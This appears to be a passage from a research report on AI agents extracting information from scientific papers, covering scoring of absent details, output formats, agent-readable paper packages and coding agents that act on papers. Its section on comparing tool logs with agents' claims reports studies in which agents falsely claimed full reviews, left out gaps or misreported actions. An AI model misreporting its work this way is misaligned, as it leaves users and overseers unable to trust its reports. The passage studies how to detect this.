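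Another option is to have a second reader search without seeing the first result. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) did this for density functional theory (DFT), a method of calculating the properties of materials. An expert looked for nine required parameters in 25 papers and made 201 judgments without seeing the model's output. Only 18% were "not reported", so a system that always answered "reported" would be right 82% of the time. The study therefore also used a correlation measure that gives such a system a score of zero. The model never found the size of the basis set (the functions that describe the electrons), which was one of the nine parameters. Scoring each item separately can reveal that a model consistently misses one that is present, which an average would hide.

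The third test compares the tool log with what the agent says it read. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review files in five scenarios, such as vetting mathematical proofs or auditing code. All the files fitted into each model's input, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. A file counted as opened if a single line unique to it reached the agent. Results for six of the models:

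| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

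Most models had 100 runs, but Gemini had 40 because it refused three of the scenarios. Across models, agents either claimed that the review was complete or didn't mention the gap in 80.4% of incomplete reviews. Grok seldom made a false claim, but it usually didn't mention the gap, so checking only for false statements would miss most of its misleading reports. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed the planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

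These were reviews of code and working documents, and a model sorted the final reports into categories, so the rates may differ for scientific papers. A paper is also usually one file, which this rule would count as opened after the agent had read a single line, so a test on papers should record which sections reached the agent.

An agent can also make the opposite error and say that its tools returned nothing when they returned something. Jeong's scoring checklists list this as a behaviour to penalise, but published counts don't seem to isolate it, and the nearest ones use broader categories. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 13 of 339 inaccurate claims (3.8%) misreported whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, 10.3% of the reports concerned false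 accounts of what the agent did.

A program can catch the simplest version of this error by checking the answer against the number of results in the log. It also has to distinguish an empty result from a failed request.

### An output format with a "nothing usable" state

The table shows a possible format, completed for the excerpt and three tasks:

| Field | Train a 125M-parameter model | Train a 7B-parameter model | Choose a reaction temperature |
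|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Usable | Nothing usable | Nothing usable |
| Reason | – | Details present, not applicable | Topic absent |
| Text read | Lines 41–44 | Lines 41–44 | Lines 41–44 |
| Search terms | warm-up, warmup, learning rate, LR | warm-up, 7B, billion, larger | temperature, °C, reaction |
| Nearest passage | Lines 41–42 | Lines 41–43 | None |
| Explanation | The loss fell from 2.31 to 2.27 with a 2,000-step warm-up; the learning rate is missing | The experiment used 125M parameters, and the authors tested no larger model | The lines concern language-model training |
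| Next step | Try the setting; look for the learning rate | Treat the setting as an idea to test | Check the title and abstract, then drop the paper |

The reason is one of the five states, so software can count how often each occurs or send unparsed papers to a different parser. The verdicts in the table apply only to lines 41–44. If the user had asked about the whole paper, the reason in the last two columns would have to be "part unread".

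No published experiment seems to have tested whether a field like this reduces invented content or encourages agents to give up too early. A test could remove the usable item from half of a set of papers, then run the same agent on the whole set with and without the field. Comparing the runs would show whether the field reduces invented items in the altered papers and whether it increases missed items in the others.

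Some studies of data extraction give partial evidence. In a small check of 100 fields in *A General Pipeline for Digesting Scientific Literature* (2026), the system had left 59 empty, and all 59 were correctly left empty. This shows that a model that is allowed to leave fields empty can do so correctly, but the check did not compare this with a system that lacked the option.

When a model gives its verdict in one field and its reason or evidence in another, the two can contradict each other. The DFT study asked for a "reported" flag and a supporting quotation for each parameter. In 30 cases (5.7%), the model set the flag to "reported" and then quoted a passage stating that the authors had not reported the value. The model had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do this less often. A second check of the flag against the quotation could catch such cases.

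Strict checks can also make a paper appear to lack information that it contains. In *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026), a model often extracted the right information, but a later step deleted it because the evidence was spread over several sentences or needed some interpretation. The final record then looked the same as one for a review that lacked the information. A system could avoid this by storing "found but not verified" separately. The sarcoma system requires a quotation for every answer except an empty one, so "unknown" is the easiest answer to get through the check. Asking for the nearest passage when the answer is empty would make "unknown" take some work too.

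Benchmarks score empty fields differently. The February benchmark *ExtractBench* (2026) distinguishes a field the model explicitly marks as empty from one it leaves out. A different benchmark from July, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), gives full credit in both cases when the document has no value for the field. An invented value lowers both precision and recall. This scoring favors an empty field over an invented value, but it gives a model that skipped the question the same credit as one that looked and found nothing.

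### Details that papers leave out

Often the agent has read the whole paper and the detail isn't there. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing 23 machine-learning conference papers against the papers' PDFs. The PDFs fully specified 45.4% of all the requirements and 37.3% of those about writing code. Missing hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, made up 26.2% of all the gaps. A reader who wants one setting needs far fewer of these requirements than someone reproducing a whole paper.

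Liu and colleagues propose replacing the paper with a package of files for agents. It holds the claims and reasoning, the code with all its settings, a record of failed attempts, and the raw results behind each claim. They compared these packages with the ordinary material, usually a PDF and a code repository, on 450 questions:

| Questions | Ordinary material | Package |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the PDF, 23 published papers | 89.8% | 96.7% |
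| Results and methods, 7 tasks without a published paper | 51.4% | 92.1% |
| Settings and other details | 67.8% | 92.6% |
| Failed attempts | 15.7% | 81.4% |
| All 450 | 72.4% | 93.7% |

Most of the overall gain comes from extra information in the packages rather than from their format. The team built them partly from the experts' requirements and from logs of failed runs, which the other agent didn't have. The first row is the closest to a fair test of the format, and the gain there is 7 points. In the row on failed attempts, the agent with ordinary material gave mostly short, empty answers. Those answers were probably right, since the material didn't contain the information, but the scoring counted them as failures.

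The packages also raised the success rate in reproducing experiments from 57.4% to 64.4%. Results were better on eight papers, worse on two and about the same on five. The packages again drew partly on the experts' requirements, and the judge scored the work against requirements for the same papers, so the packages may have contained some of the details the judge was checking for.

To save space, the package leaves out hedges and instead marks where a judgment came from, which could make claims less well supported. Applying this rule to line 44, "A longer warm-up may help further", could produce claim C unless the entry marked the statement as a guess.

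*paper.json* (Canedo, 2026) proposes the much smaller change of adding one file to the PDF. The file contains numbered claims and definitions, a list of things the paper does not claim, and the exact command for producing each figure. For the excerpt, it could list the drop in loss at 125 million parameters as a claim and "warm-up helps larger models" as a non-claim. An agent working on the 7-billion-parameter task could then cite the non-claim directly. The command might also contain the missing learning rate. Canedo estimates that writing a minimal file takes less than an hour.

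The evidence so far comes from a pilot with five papers and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Canedo says not to treat the pilot as a measurement. In one case, an agent without the file pieced together a plausible but nonexistent command from a framework's name and a link to the code, while the agent with the file copied the right one. It is not yet known whether numbered claims improve citations or whether lists of what a paper does not claim stop agents from overextending results. The accompanying software checks that the numbers in the file match those in the paper, but not that the statements are accurate. Canedo warns that an outdated file is worse than none because agents will trust it.

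### How many papers lead to a change in the code

Coding agents that read papers before they edit a program give a practical measure of how often papers contain something usable, but the few published counts come from companies describing their own products. Paper Lantern (2026), which sells agents access to a collection of computer science papers, had an agent improve the training of a small language model in 100 short experiments. Its tool considered 520 papers and cited 100, and the agent tried ideas from 25. Of the 14 techniques the company lists from that run, 12 helped and two didn't suit the model. If each of the 12 had come from a different paper, about 2% of the papers considered would have led to an improvement.

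The same agent improved the loss by 3.67% without the tool and 4.05% with it. Each version was run only once, so chance could explain the difference. The account also contradicts itself about what happened when the agent without the tool halved the batch size (the amount of data per training step), describing this as a failure in one place and as that agent's biggest success in another. Removing the warm-up was one of the techniques that helped, on a model of about 7 million parameters. An agent that applied the advice in the invented excerpt to that model would have done the reverse.

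SkyPilot's agent kept five changes from more than 30 experiments on llama.cpp. The company found studying rival programs more productive than searching for papers, and credits two of the five changes directly to other code. SkyPilot doesn't report how many papers the agent read or how many led to a change.

A failed experiment doesn't always mean that the paper had nothing usable. For part of SkyPilot's run, a fault in the agent's test script made it report 14 tokens per second instead of 52, so several experiments used a wrong baseline. The procedure in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) guards against some of these errors. The agent has to reproduce the paper's result before changing anything, which exposes differences between the paper and its code. It then logs each idea it tries and why, and stops after a set limit if it can't reach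 the target.
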